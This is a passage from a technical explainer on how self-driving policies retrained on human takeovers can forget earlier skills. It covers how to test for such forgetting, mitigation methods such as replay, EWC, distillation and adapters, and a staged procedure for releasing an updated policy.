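Ordinary over-training is another possible explanation. The policy may have fitted the 44 routes and simple reward so closely that it drove worse everywhere else, or its updates may have become unstable. The results across skills give this explanation some support. If the policy had forgotten skills for lack of practice, the neglected ones should have declined most. Instead, overtaking declined most, even though it made up 22.7 percent of the practice routes and only 15.8 percent of the test routes. Emergency braking made up a smaller share of the practice routes than of the test routes, yet it ended slightly above its starting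 level.

The two explanations can both be true, since overfitting to recent drives is one way to overwrite an old skill. To tell them apart, a team could test the two-round and five-round versions on the practice routes and on the original imitation scenes. If success keeps rising on the practice routes while it falls elsewhere, the policy has overfitted. If the old skills return when old scenes go back into the training data, forgetting is the better explanation. *MindDrive* reports neither test for the later rounds and gives only one result for each number of rounds.

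### What vision-language models lose

Many recent driving policies start from a vision-language model, a network trained on general images and text to describe scenes and answer questions. These models are attractive mainly because they may recognise things that rarely appear in driving data, such as a goose or a fallen rock. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this knowledge survives further training, or fine-tuning, on driving scenes.

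They assembled 180,000 scenes from 15 sources, with about 900,000 questions and answers for training. To build a separate test of forgetting, they scored how rare each element of a scene was:

rarity = log((N + α) / (n + α))

N is the number of images, n is the number that contain the element, and α is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In a collection of 200,000 images, an element that appears in 20 of them scores about 9.2, and one that appears in half of them scores 0.7. The software added up the scores in each image and adjusted for the number of objects, so that images wouldn't score high just for being crowded. People then checked about 2,500 of the highest-scoring images and kept 1,000.

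Each model had to name the noteworthy objects in these images without hints. Another language model graded the answers, with 1 point for an object the model clearly recognised, 0.5 for a vague mention and 0 for a miss. The *knowledge retention rate* is the average score after fine-tuning divided by the average score before it. Mao and colleagues tested ten published driving models, including these:

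| Driving model | Score before fine-tuning | Score after | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecogDrive-8B | 55.2 | 41.3 | 75% |
| ImpromptuVLA-7B | 47.7 | 32.2 | 68% |
| Mini-Intern, trained on BDD-X | 37.1 | 19.8 | 53% |
| Mini-Intern, trained on DriveLM | 37.1 | 13.3 | 36% |
| WiseAD | 19.7 | 5.2 | 26% |

The last column shows the ratio of the published scores. The paper reports 30 percent for WiseAD, which doesn't match those scores. Models trained on more varied data generally retained more, so Mao and colleagues recommend varied data. The published models also differ in their starting networks and training methods, so the table can't isolate the effect of variety.

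A comparison on a single model, Qwen2.5VL-3B, is cleaner:

| What trained | Scene description | Traffic questions | Noteworthy objects | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.6 | 28.7 | 36.8 | – |
| All the weights | 54.7 | 35.4 | 23.6 | 64.3% |
| One small set of added weights | 53.1 | 22.3 | 23.8 | 64.6% |
| Several experts | 57.7 | 35.0 | 27.4 | 74.4% |
| Several experts and learned prompts | 58.8 | 41.0 | 29.0 | 79.0% |

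Training all the weights improved the answers about traffic but lowered the model's score on noteworthy objects by over a third. Training a single small set of added weights (LoRA) is a common precaution against forgetting, but here it preserved hardly any more of that score, and the answers about traffic got worse.

The last row shows the Driving Expert Adapter, the remedy that Mao and colleagues propose. It leaves the original weights untouched and adds two parts. The first learns several prompts, which are lists of numbers, and adds the ones that best fit the question to the start of it. The second contains several experts, each a small set of weights for a kind of scene, such as a dense junction, a highway merge or bad weather. A gating network uses the prompt and features such as visibility and traffic density to select the most relevant experts, then combines their outputs. Training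 on fog should therefore mostly change the weights that the model uses in fog.

The score still fell by about a fifth with the adapter. Freezing the original weights preserves what they store, but the experts change the model's output, so it can still stop mentioning something it used to recognise.

Mao and colleagues tested what the models wrote, not how they drove. A fine-tuned model may also have learned to list fewer objects, which would lower its score even if it could still recognise the ones it left out. Asking the model directly whether there is a rock on the road would help to distinguish lost knowledge from a change in answering style. The paper shows one case in which RecogDrive overlooked kerbs and rocks that its original model had recognised, and RecogDrive planned an unsafe path, but closed-loop tests would be needed to show how often this happens.

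### How forgotten skills bring takeovers back

An update that greatly improves a policy in a rare situation can still leave a supervisor with more takeovers overall if it makes the policy slightly worse in a common one. Suppose a shift includes 2 roadworks sites and 40 merges. If an update cuts the share of roadworks sites that need a takeover from 60 to 15 percent but raises the share of merges that need one from 1 to 4 percent, the expected number of takeovers per shift rises from 1.6 to 1.9.

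| | Takeovers per shift before | Takeovers per shift after |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Merges | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Total | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The new takeovers also come where the supervisor least expects them. After weeks of watching the car merge well, the supervisor may check the mirrors less and hold the wheel more loosely during merges, saving their attention for roadworks. They may therefore take over later when a merge goes wrong. The team must then collect corrections again for a skill it had already paid people to teach.

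A supervisor should therefore know which skills got worse in testing before the new version's first drive, and should treat every skill as unproven until that version has performed it several times. Drivers of deployed cars rarely get such a briefing, so their cars need stricter tests before release.

### Testing for forgetting

A takeover rate can't show forgetting reliably, because the route, the traffic and the supervisor all change. Testing the policy on a fixed set of old scenes removes these differences. In *CARVE* (2026), a study of automated chip design, a policy solved 80 of 100 fixed cases after learning one task, 22 after training on a second and 75 after retraining on the first. Because the cases were the same each time, the drop can't be explained by harder cases.

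A driving team can apply the same idea as follows:

1. **Choose the scenes.** List every skill the car uses, including those that no update will train. Collect closed-loop scenes for each, add places where takeovers have stopped, and keep them all out of training.
2. **Test the deployed version.** Record whether it passes each scene, along with its speed and time spent stationary. Run it twice to check whether the simulator gives the same result.
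3. **Set limits.** Decide before training how large a loss would block the release. A gain at roadworks shouldn't cancel out new collisions while merging.
4. **Test the update.** Run the new version from the same starting positions, and count the scenes lost and gained for each skill.
5. **Repeat the training.** Train the update again with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the data, and see which losses recur.
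6. **Confirm.** Test any skill that seems worse on a reserve set of scenes, and watch the failures.

McNemar's exact test uses the counts of losses and gains from step 4 to check whether the update affected a skill overall. If it had no overall effect, each changed scene would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. In the merging example, 20 losses and 4 gains would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0015). With a quarter as many scenes, the same proportions would give 5 losses and 1 gain, which would be weak evidence (p = 0.22).

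To plan the size of the test, let l be the share of scenes the team expects to lose and g the share it expects to gain. The number of scenes that gives about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference is roughly

n = 7.84 × (l + g) / (l − g)²

With l = 0.20 and g = 0.04, n is about 74. With l = 0.08 and g = 0.03, a net loss of 5 points, n is about 345. A test with 20 scenes per skill will therefore miss most moderate losses, and the 245 cut-in scenes that Ren and colleagues used were too few to confirm a small one. Li and colleagues estimate that they would have needed 63 to 90 scenes in each of seven groups to detect a change of 0.05 in their average score. On their larger set of 630 scenes, every final version they tested scored below the deployed one, including two that had looked equal to it on a set of 56 scenes.

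The repeated training in step 5 matters because a policy's results change on many scenes for no useful reason. In *ContinualDrive*, each PlanTF update in the main series changed the result on 26 to 29 percent of scenes from groups it hadn't trained on, although the success rate on those scenes fell by only 0.6 to 6 points. Two training runs that differed only in their random seed gave different results on 4 to 13 of 56 scenes. If an updated policy fails six scenes it used to pass, and a second run of the same update fails six different ones, this points more to unstable training than to the loss of a particular skill. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) made a comparable check for image classifiers, using random weight changes to estimate how much forgetting would occur by chance.

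Testing many skills also produces false alarms. With 20 skills and a threshold of p = 0.05, an update that harmed nothing could still set off about one alarm, which is why step 6 uses fresh scenes. The reserve set also protects against the gradual overfitting that occurs if the team keeps choosing the version that does best on the fixed scenes.

### Forgetting, new situations and changed roads

When takeovers return after an update, the team can't determine the cause from the log alone. Wang and Zhou note that a recorded disengagement may follow the driver's input, a cancellation or an exit by the system. Even a necessary takeover can have causes other than forgetting, such as a situation the car never learned to handle or a change in the road. Zhu, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing autonomy through lifelong learning*, also distinguish forgetting from drift, in which uncertain conditions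 change how well a system's options work.

Keeping the old version of the policy makes these causes easier to separate. The team rebuilds the new takeover in simulation and runs both versions on it, then runs both on an older recording of the same place or manoeuvre:

| Likely cause | Older recording | New takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Old version passes, new version fails | Old version passes, new version fails |
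| New kind of situation | No comparable recording | Both fail |
| Changed road | Both pass | Both fail |
| Unnecessary takeover | Both pass | Both pass |

Suppose drivers start taking over again at a junction where the car used to turn left without trouble. If the old version still makes the turn in the rebuilt scene and the new one doesn't, the update damaged the skill. If both versions fail because the council has moved the turning lane, the takeovers would have returned without the update.

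Labels can make it hard to tell whether a planner forgot a skill or never learned it. *ContinualDrive* names one group of scenes after pickup and drop-off areas, and nearly all the group's test scenes show them, but all its training scenes come from car parks. A planner that fails those test scenes after the update may never have learned to handle them. The team has to check that the deployed version could pass a scene before counting a failure on it as forgetting.

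The next update needs old recordings of a skill if the policy has forgotten it, and new corrections if the policy faced a new kind of situation. At the altered junction, the old recordings would do harm because they would train the car to turn from a lane that no longer exists.

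## Updating a policy without losing earlier skills

Every way of preventing forgetting keeps the old policy's training data, weights or outputs, or the policy itself. *Intent-driven embodied artificial intelligence*, a review of robot learning, lists replaying old data, protecting important weights and adding new modules as the common methods. These methods differ in what a team has to store and in which skills the policy may still forget.

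### Mixing old driving into each batch

The simplest way to prevent forgetting is to train on old and new data together. TakeVLA, the method from *Learning from Mistakes* that adds written warnings, draws each training sample from its takeover recordings with 20 percent probability and otherwise from its original training data.

The original data contain about 3.1 million frames. Suppose a round of takeovers adds 10,000. If the software drew frames at random from the combined data, only about one batch in four would contain a takeover frame. Raising their share to 20 percent of each batch makes takeover frames about 60 times as common. Over 5,000 batches, training then uses each takeover frame ten times on average but at most 13 percent of the old frames, so replay doesn't stop a policy from memorising the takeovers.

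The braking example from the discussion of forgetting shows how the share affects both skills. A policy brakes with strength w beside parked cars and w + v when it detects a pedestrian, and the right values are 0.1 and 0.9. Training starts from w = 0.1 and v = 0, with a step size of 0.25. After ten steps, the policy brakes like this:

| Takeover share of each batch | Braking without a pedestrian (right value 0.1) | Braking for a pedestrian (right value 0.9) |
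|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| 80% | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.90 |

A larger share teaches the new skill faster but does more damage to the old one. At 20 percent the damage is temporary, and after 50 steps the policy brakes at 0.10 and 0.89, close to the right values for the two situations. At 100 percent, further training changes nothing.

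If the policy had only the weight w, it would settle at 0.26 in both situations with a 20 percent share, and further training would not help. So when an old skill drops early in an update, a team can try training for longer at the same share. If both skills level off below the target, the network may be unable to tell the two situations apart, in which case changing the share will only improve one skill at the expense of the other.

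Even a small store of old data can help a lot. Li and colleagues kept 512 random samples from each completed group of scenes, at most 3,072 out of 413,939. Training on the group labelled "stationary in traffic" badly damaged Diffusion Planner when that group came last, and replaying the stored samples removed 98.8 percent of the damage. When the same group came first, replay removed none of the damage, because the store was still empty and the researchers had kept no data from the planner's original training. A team should therefore add samples from the original training data to the store before the first update.

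Replay also protects only the skills that the stored examples cover. Even with replay, Diffusion Planner's average path error rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres on the group that none of the updates trained it on. More than half of the rise had occurred by the end of the first update, although a change in how the researchers handled the planner's weights may explain part of it.

Choosing which frames to store at random is risky for rare skills. If one frame in 1,000 shows a pedestrian stepping out, a random store of 512 frames has only a 40 percent chance of including one. A team can reserve space for each rare situation, or use a vision-language model to find clear examples and replay them alongside a core of older data. *H2C* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) selects the samples to replay and reports 22.71 percent less forgetting on average than in the networks it started from. Its models predict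 how road users will move and don't control a car.

Replay mainly requires storage, access to old recordings and extra training time. In Li and colleagues' study, it increased the number of samples the planners processed by 19 percent. Teams using replay also have to remove recordings of roads that have since changed.

### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from 2017, doesn't replay old data. It measures how much each weight matters to the old skills, then makes important weights harder to change:

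loss = error on new data + (λ/2) × sum of Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value before the update, Fᵢ is its importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To calculate Fᵢ, the software runs the old policy on old data and measures how strongly the log probability of the policy's action responds to a small change in the weight. It squares each response and averages the squares over the data.

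The penalty approximates how much an update raises the policy's error on the old data, without needing that data during the update. After the earlier training, this error is near a minimum, so a small change in a weight raises it roughly in proportion to the square of the change. Fᵢ estimates how steeply the error rises as weight i changes.

In the braking example, w matters in scenes without a pedestrian and v has no effect there. With importances of 1 for w and 0 for v, the loss is

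(w + v − 0.9)² + (λ/2) × (w − 0.1)²

This is zero when w = 0.1 and v = 0.8, so the policy learns to brake for pedestrians without changing how it drives past parked cars. Without the penalty, training on the pedestrian scenes stopped at w = 0.5 and v = 0.4.

EWC can't help if ordinary driving and the correction need different values of the same weight. With w alone and λ = 8, the policy settles at 0.26, the same value that replay with 20 percent takeovers produced. A stronger penalty would protect ordinary driving by preventing the policy from learning the correction.

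The importances can also be misleading. If v also affects braking for cyclists, but the old data contained no cyclists, its measured importance is zero and the update can change it without penalty. EWC also scores each weight separately. If an old skill depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one by 0.3 and lowering the other by 0.3 would do no harm, but EWC would penalise both changes.

For a policy with 140 million weights, EWC stores an old value and an importance for each weight, which takes about 1.1 gigabytes at four bytes per number. That is small compared with a fleet's recordings. But someone must calculate the importances while the old data still exist, so a team that receives only finished weights from a supplier can't calculate them.

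Gradient projection protects combinations of weights instead. Before each training step, the software removes the part of the change that would affect the network's response to old inputs. In the pedestrian scenes, a step would raise w and v equally. Removing the part that affects braking without a pedestrian leaves only the change to v, and training again ends at w = 0.1 and v = 0.8.

Li and colleagues tested a partial version of this method but not EWC. The partial version stored less than 80 kilobytes per planner and removed 97.1 percent of the damage from the "stationary in traffic" group when that group came last. The protection was imperfect, partly because the training algorithm rescales each step after the projection. In one run the researchers traced, about 10 percent of the change in one set of added weights still fell in the directions the method was supposed to protect.

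### Matching the old policy's outputs

A weight can change a lot without changing how the car drives, so a team may prefer to constrain the outputs. In *distillation*, one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. To prevent forgetting, the old policy supplies the targets for ordinary scenes while the new policy also learns from takeovers:

loss = error on takeovers + μ × difference from the old policy's outputs

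The weight μ controls how closely the new policy has to follow the old one. Replay requires a recording of good human driving in each old scene, but this method needs only camera footage of an ordinary street, because the old policy's outputs on that footage serve as the training targets. The old network must either run on every such scene during training or have its outputs stored beforehand.

When a policy gives each action a probability, a common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

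KL = sum of new probability × log(new probability / old probability)

Suppose the old policy has a 90 percent chance of continuing past parked cars and a 10 percent chance of braking. If the new policy's probabilities are 85 and 15 percent, the divergence is 0.01. If they are 50 and 50 percent, the divergence is 0.51, so the penalty falls mostly on large changes.

A new policy trained to match the old one's outputs also learns the old one's mistakes. At the cones, the old policy steers 0 and the correction is −0.4. Giving the two targets equal weight trains the new policy to steer −0.2, into the cones. The team should therefore match outputs only in scenes where the old policy drives well, which means it still has to test those scenes.

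Which version of the policy supplies the targets also matters. TakeVLA adds a KL penalty to its reinforcement learning stage, using the policy just trained on the takeovers as the reference instead of the one from before the round. The penalty can prevent further loss of skills during reinforcement learning, but it can't restore a skill already lost in the takeover training. TakeVLA relies on the 80 percent of original data for that.

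Distillation can support much longer training. *Uncertainty-Guided Never-Ending Learning to Drive* (Lai, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2024) updates a camera-based policy on a continuing stream of unlabelled video. It combines distillation with a step that cleans the samples and another that retains earlier knowledge. According to Li and colleagues, the main evidence that this policy retains what it learned comes from recorded driving, which is weaker evidence than a closed-loop test.

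### Training only part of the network

A team can also freeze most of the weights. Ren and colleagues did this with their production policy, training only the parts that plan paths and choose among them. This saves computing power and leaves the policy's object detection unchanged, but it can't correct detection errors in the frozen layers.

Another option is to freeze the whole original network and add small trainable layers called adapters. For Li and colleagues, these amounted to about 33,000 weights in PlanTF and 37,000 in Diffusion Planner, or 1.6 and 0.6 percent of the originals. The table shows closed-loop scores from 0 to 1 after all seven updates, for two orders of the same groups:

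| Update method | PlanTF | PlanTF, order reversed | Diffusion Planner | Diffusion Planner, order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed version, no update | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.823 | 0.823 |
| All weights | 0.258 | 0.364 | 0.538 | 0.679 |
| Adapters only | 0.378 | 0.454 | 0.318 | 0.776 |
| Adapters and replay | 0.454 | 0.482 | 0.828 | 0.786 |
| Adapters and gradient projection | 0.406 | 0.510 | 0.832 | 0.821 |

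Adapters alone did better than training all the weights in three of the four columns but much worse in the other, where the last group was "stationary in traffic". In every order tested, training on that group harmed performance on the other groups about twice as much with adapters as with full training. Combining adapters with replay or projection helped most.

None of these methods clearly improved on the deployed planners. Diffusion Planner's small gains in the table disappeared on the larger set of 630 scenes, where it scored 0.820 with replay and 0.829 with projection, compared with 0.851 for the deployed version. The comparison supports using replay or projection to limit damage, but these updates weren't worth releasing.

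Using LoRA instead of these adapters gave a milder version of the same result. Diffusion Planner's score fell to 0.527 when the damaging group came last, but stayed within 0.03 of the deployed version's in the other two orders.

New skills can also have their own weights. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward zero-forget continual learning for interactive trajectory prediction*, add a new expert network to a motion predictor when the existing ones don't match the new data closely enough. A second network estimates which expert was trained on scenes most like the current one. The predictor forgot nothing when the researchers told it which task each scene belonged to. When it had to select the expert itself, forgetting was much lower than usual but not zero, because the system can select the wrong expert. Zhu and colleagues list several older methods that expand a network in a similar way.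 All of them use more memory as skills accumulate, which matters on a car's onboard computer.

### Keeping the old policy as a fallback

The old policy can stay in the car unchanged while a new one learns alongside it. *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, DCARL. The new policy learns by reinforcement learning from data that the car collects while driving, with no lengthy training beforehand. It takes control only where confidence in an improvement is high, and the old policy drives everywhere else.

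DCARL uses a worst-case confidence value, so a promising average isn't enough. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the default policy averages 70 points in a certain kind of junction. The new policy averages 78 over five attempts, with a standard deviation of 20. A cautious estimate, which the true average should exceed 95 percent of the time, is

78 − 1.645 × 20 / √5 = 63

The cautious estimate is below 70, so the default policy keeps control. If the average is still 78 after 50 attempts, the cautious estimate rises to 73 and the new policy takes over at these junctions.

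Cao, Jiang and colleagues define continuous improvement as more training always improving or maintaining current performance. In simulation and on an experimental car, their method, DCARL, matched or outperformed the default policy at every stage. They also demonstrated it on a car at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. DCARL addresses forgetting directly because a bad update leaves the default policy intact, while the planners in *ContinualDrive* had to overwrite or alter theirs.

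"Guaranteed" improvement is a strong claim, however, and any guarantee of this kind depends on several assumptions.

The score has to measure everything that matters, including rare disasters. Suppose a new policy scores 2 points more than the default on an ordinary drive but crashes once in 200 drives, losing 1,000 points each time. On average, it scores about 3 points less per drive than the default. Yet 50 trial drives have a 78 percent chance of containing no crash, in which case the new policy would look reliably better.

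An estimate from trials is reliable only if future driving resembles them. An estimate from dry roads can be precise and still be wrong in snow. The software also has to identify which kind of situation the car is in, or it will apply confidence from one junction to another that only looks similar.

Repeated decisions create more chances for error. With 95 percent confidence in each decision, a new policy that is no better than the default in any of 100 kinds of situation would take control in about five of them. Small losses can also build up if each accepted policy becomes the next default. With a 5 percent chance of accepting a worse policy at each of ten releases, the chance of accepting at least one worse policy is about 40 percent. Comparing every version with both its predecessor and the original would reveal a gradual decline.

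Finally, the fallback has to be able to take control at whatever position and speed the new policy has left the car. It may handle a junction well when it approaches at its own speed, but be unable to stop if the new policy has already entered too fast. The comparison therefore has to cover the whole manoeuvre, including the handover.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the car is only guaranteed to do no worse than its default policy. If that policy fails at roadworks, the combined system can keep failing there until the learner has enough evidence to take control. The car must also run two policies and a confidence estimate at once. This is a good way to add a skill to a policy that people already trust, but the result still needs testing.

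### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

Reinforcement learning on a policy's own driving might forget less than imitating a person, because it strengthens actions the policy already tries. Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the policy has these probabilities:

| Action | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After copying the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on (hits the pedestrian) | 60% | 0% | 0% |
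| Brake gently | 30% | 75% | 0% |
| Move left | 9% | 22.5% | 0% |
| Brake hard | 1% | 2.5% | 100% |

Every action except carrying on is safe. A reinforcement learner rewarded only for safety can succeed by dropping the unsafe action and keeping the relative probabilities of the rest, which gives a KL divergence of 0.9 from the old policy. If the supervisor braked hard, full imitation moves all the probability to hard braking, which the old policy almost never chose, and the divergence is 4.6. This larger change in the policy probably requires larger changes to weights that other skills also use.

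This argument only describes a tendency. The table shows the smallest change that would earn the full reward, but a learner can go on to make much larger ones. A small change in how the policy drives beside parked cars can also have large effects elsewhere. A policy that never tries a safe action can't learn it from its own driving, so it needs a demonstration.

Driving experiments give little support for relying on reinforcement learning alone to preserve earlier skills. *MindDrive*'s policy and the one that Liu, Li and colleagues retrained on difficult scenes both lost some earlier skill during reinforcement learning, although neither experiment compared the two kinds of training on equal terms.

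A policy can still learn something from practice that its supervisor didn't show it. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes nine rounds of real-world driving and retraining, with an expert taking over when necessary. When an obstacle vehicle cut in, the expert usually stopped abruptly. The policy gradually learned to pass behind the vehicle and stopped less. Nine rounds in the same scenario are good evidence that the new skill kept improving, but they don't test whether the policy kept its older skills.

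To compare the two methods fairly, a team would start both from the same policy, train them on the same takeover scenes, and stop each when its policy passes, say, 80 percent of the new cases. The team would then count how many old cases each updated policy no longer passes. Stopping both after equal training time would be misleading, because the method that had learned less would probably also have forgotten less.

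### Why not retrain on everything?

A team that still has all its old data could retrain on old and new recordings together instead of updating in stages. This is the strongest objection to the methods above, and retraining is often the better choice where it is practical. Li and colleagues found that training Diffusion Planner's adapters on all seven groups at once gave a score of 0.822, compared with 0.318 for training on one group at a time in the original order. PlanTF also recovered much of its loss when the groups were no longer separate.

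But neither planner beat its deployed version. For PlanTF, training on all the data together cut the average path error on recorded scenes from 3.56 metres to 3.23 when all weights were updated and to 2.95 with adapters, yet every closed-loop score got worse. Joint training avoids the problems caused by training in sequence, but an update can still go wrong in all the other ways.

It also leaves open how much weight to give the takeovers. Ren and colleagues' 186 hours of takeover segments would make up about 0.2 percent of a dataset like the 80,000 hours used to train Huawei's policy. At that share, only one in every four or five batches of 100 samples would contain a takeover. The team still has to choose a larger share, and faces the same trade-off as with replay.

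Full retraining isn't always possible. A supplier may provide only the weights, without the training data, or privacy rules may require a company to delete recordings. In live training, the supervisor can't wait days between drives for a new policy.

A retrained policy can also fail, just because training started from different random numbers, in places where the old one succeeded. A reasonable compromise is to retrain everything occasionally and make small, protected updates in between, provided every version goes through the same tests.

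For the small updates, a team that still has its old data should try replay first, because it doesn't require estimating which weights matter and has the strongest evidence from driving tests. Gradient projection is a sensible alternative when keeping recordings is difficult. Matching the old policy's outputs is most useful when there is plenty of unlabelled footage of situations that policy handles well. A team should want closed-loop driving results for EWC before choosing it over replay, even though its logic is appealing.

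### Releasing an updated policy

Suppose a team has retrained its policy on takeovers at roadworks, which made up 20 percent of each batch. The team can use the following procedure to decide whether to deploy the new version to other cars.

1. **Freeze the candidate and save the old version.** Store the weights, software, sensor settings and training data list for both. Write down the limits for release now, before anyone has seen a result. For example, the new version must pass at least 75 percent of closed-lane scenes, lose no more than 3 percentage points on any older skill and cause no new collision with a pedestrian.

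2. **Test the new cases.** Run both versions in closed-loop scenes from roadworks sites that the team kept out of training, including harmless scenes where the car should carry on. Errors on recorded paths can't replace this test, as the PlanTF results showed.

3. **Test the old cases.** Run both versions on the fixed set of old scenes and count the losses and gains for each skill. Diffusion Planner with adapters alone lost 28 of the 48 scenes it used to pass and gained 2. With replay, it lost 1 and gained 2.

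4. **Test every version that will drive.** A good final version can hide a bad one before it. In one order of updates, the "stationary in traffic" group came fourth and ruined Diffusion Planner's adapters, and the fifth update repaired them. The final score was only 0.046 below the version with replay. But a company releasing after each update would have put the damaged policy on the road in the meantime.

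5. **Drive with supervisors.** Brief them on which skills got worse in testing, then cover both roadworks and ordinary routes. Keep the supervisor ready to take over throughout, because passing every simulated case doesn't show that the simulator included every danger.

6. **Release to a few cars.** Give the new version to 50 cars and keep the old one in 50 others on similar routes over the same days. Suppose the old version needs one takeover per 200 kilometres and each car covers 100 kilometres a day. The 50 updated cars should then need about 25 takeovers a day. If takeovers occur independently, stopping the release at more than 35 would give a false alarm on about 2 percent of days. It would miss a doubling of the takeover rate on about 2 percent of days. Several takeovers at one junction aren't independent, so a real threshold should come from the fleet's own daily variation.

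7. **Expand slowly.** A small release can detect more frequent takeovers within days, but it says much less about rare crashes. Thirty days without a serious collision would be 150,000 kilometres. With 95 percent confidence, this rules out only rates above about one per 50,000 kilometres. The old-case tests therefore still matter after the first month, and each increase in the number of cars should have its own waiting period.

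8. **Roll back when a limit is broken.** Keep the old version installed so that a car can return to it while parked, and practise the switch before the release. A new version may also change the map format or sensor settings, so restoring the weights alone may not restore the old behaviour. Tell drivers which version they have. After a rollback, the car will again need help at roadworks, and someone who has grown used to the update may not expect that.

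Live training needs a shorter version of this procedure because the policy can change several times in an hour. The software can save the weights before each update and test the new policy on a small set of old cases between drives. If the new policy fails more cases than the limit allows, the software restores the saved weights. The team should keep the new takeover data, since the corrections may be good even if the update wasn't.

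These limits matter more when updates are automatic. Yang and colleagues describe continual updates to bus planners that pass between a cloud server and the vehicles without human supervision. There may be nobody watching when an update damages an old skill, so the software must be able to reject that update by itself.
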